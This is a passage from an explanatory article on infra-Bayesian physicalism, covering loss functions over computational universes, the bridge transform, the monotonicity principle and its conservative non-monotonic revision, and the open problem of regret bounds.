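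If Kosoy's belief is right, the finite examples show that a finite undogmatic ontology with a learnable reward can exist. But they do little to help a designer write "there is a clip in the box", because their states are lists of test results and the designer still has to decide which results indicate a clip.

### Rewards on computations

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, uses one ontology for all agents and defines value in terms of the computations the universe runs. A designer who cares about diamonds, for example, would write a program that simulates the physics in which diamonds make sense. The agent would then care whether the universe, whatever it is made of, runs that simulation with diamonds in it.

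The formal version starts with a set $\Gamma$ of "computational universes". Each member $\gamma$ gives a result, possibly a wrong one, for every computation under consideration. The variable $\alpha$ is the set of all members that are consistent with the physical world. If every member of $\alpha$ gives the same result for a computation, the physical world has carried out that computation. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) uses $7\times 9$ as an example. If all the members of $\alpha$ give 63, the physical world contains the answer, perhaps because someone used a calculator or arranged 63 items in a grid. If some members give 42, nothing in the physical world depends on the answer.

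The agent tries to minimize a loss function, which assigns a number to each pair $(\gamma,\alpha)$ with $\gamma$ in $\alpha$. Neither $\gamma$ nor $\alpha$ refers to the agent's senses, so these loss functions, unlike instrumental reward functions, have the same domain for all physicalist agents. Two agents have the same goal if they have the same loss function. A physicalist agent can also care about people it will never observe, such as the colonists beyond the horizon, since their minds are computations too.

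The agent still has to work out which computations its physical theories imply. A "bridge transform" does this by checking whether the physical world would be different if a computation had a different result. Suppose a light is red with probability 0.9 if a certain program outputs 1, and with probability 0.2 if it outputs 0 (own example). The two probabilities differ by 0.7, so the chance that the universe isn't running the program is at most 0.3. If the light were equally likely to be red either way, this upper limit would be 1.

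The check only makes sense if the agent is uncertain about the program's output, because an agent that was certain of it couldn't ask how the light would have behaved if the output had been different. For this reason the theory uses sets of probability distributions, and the agent judges each policy by its worst expected loss over the set.

### More computation is never worse

In the original theory, the bridge transform limits how likely it is that a program isn't running, but it never rules out that the program is running. Any description of physics may leave out small details, and those details might carry out further computations. The set therefore always includes the possibility that the universe runs every program.

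Combined with worst-case choice, this restricts what an agent can value. Suppose an agent loses 10 if the universe computes a certain painful experience anywhere, and loses nothing otherwise (own example). Whatever the agent does, in the worst case some unnoticed part of the universe computes the experience. Every policy has the same worst-case loss of 10, so the agent has no reason to prevent the pain. Only a preference for more computation can affect its choices. This restriction is the monotonicity principle, under which running more computations can never make things worse.

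The principle has strange consequences. The destruction of the universe is always the worst outcome, and no additional world can be bad on balance. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is the worst outcome and extra copies of itself never make things worse. Many people consider some possible lives and worlds worse than nothing, and the principle excludes those preferences. The affine condition also excludes some preferences, but only ones about differences the agent couldn't test.

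*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* treats this as a serious weakness of infra-Bayesianism itself, even though a fully utilitarian way of valuing outcomes could fix it. One commenter replied that worst-case choice leads to the principle only if the agent also assumes, as the physicalist theory does, that anything might be simulated somewhere. The example above supports this reply, because if the set contained only worlds in which the experience occurs when the agent allows it, worst-case choice would give the agent a reason to prevent the experience.

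Kosoy later changed the bridge transform to remove the principle, and *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* works out the new version. The "conservative" bridge transform keeps only the possibilities in which as few computations run as the hypothesis allows, plus what is needed to keep the result consistent. A program therefore runs only if there is a reason it must. This lets an agent believe that the universe isn't computing a painful experience and act to prevent it from doing so.

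Narrowing an agent's beliefs should only remove possibilities, but under the conservative transform it can also add some. The simplest case has one physical state and one computation, whose result is either 1 or 2. If the agent knows nothing about the result, the transform implies that physics and the computation are unconnected, so the universe isn't running the computation. If the agent's beliefs then narrow to a result of 1, the transform implies that the universe is running the computation, which was previously ruled out. The original transform doesn't have this problem, because it never ruled anything out.

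Kosoy thinks the old principle still reflects a fact about learning. An agent can find out that a program is running, but it can't be confident that one isn't, because it would have to search everywhere. This would limit the guarantees any theory could give to an agent that wants to prevent something.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls the lack of a connection to learning theory the largest remaining gap. Nobody has defined a suitable notion of regret for physicalist agents or proved a bound on it, whereas Theorem 2 provides both for some instrumental rewards. Kosoy has sketched one approach, in which the agent learns facts about mathematics by running programs and uses them to plan under its prior about the physical world. This approach doesn't rely on learning which physical hypothesis is true, because traps make that impossible in general. Kosoy also thinks there may be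 a natural way to translate hidden rewards into rewards on computations, which would let a designer write a goal once and use it in either theory.
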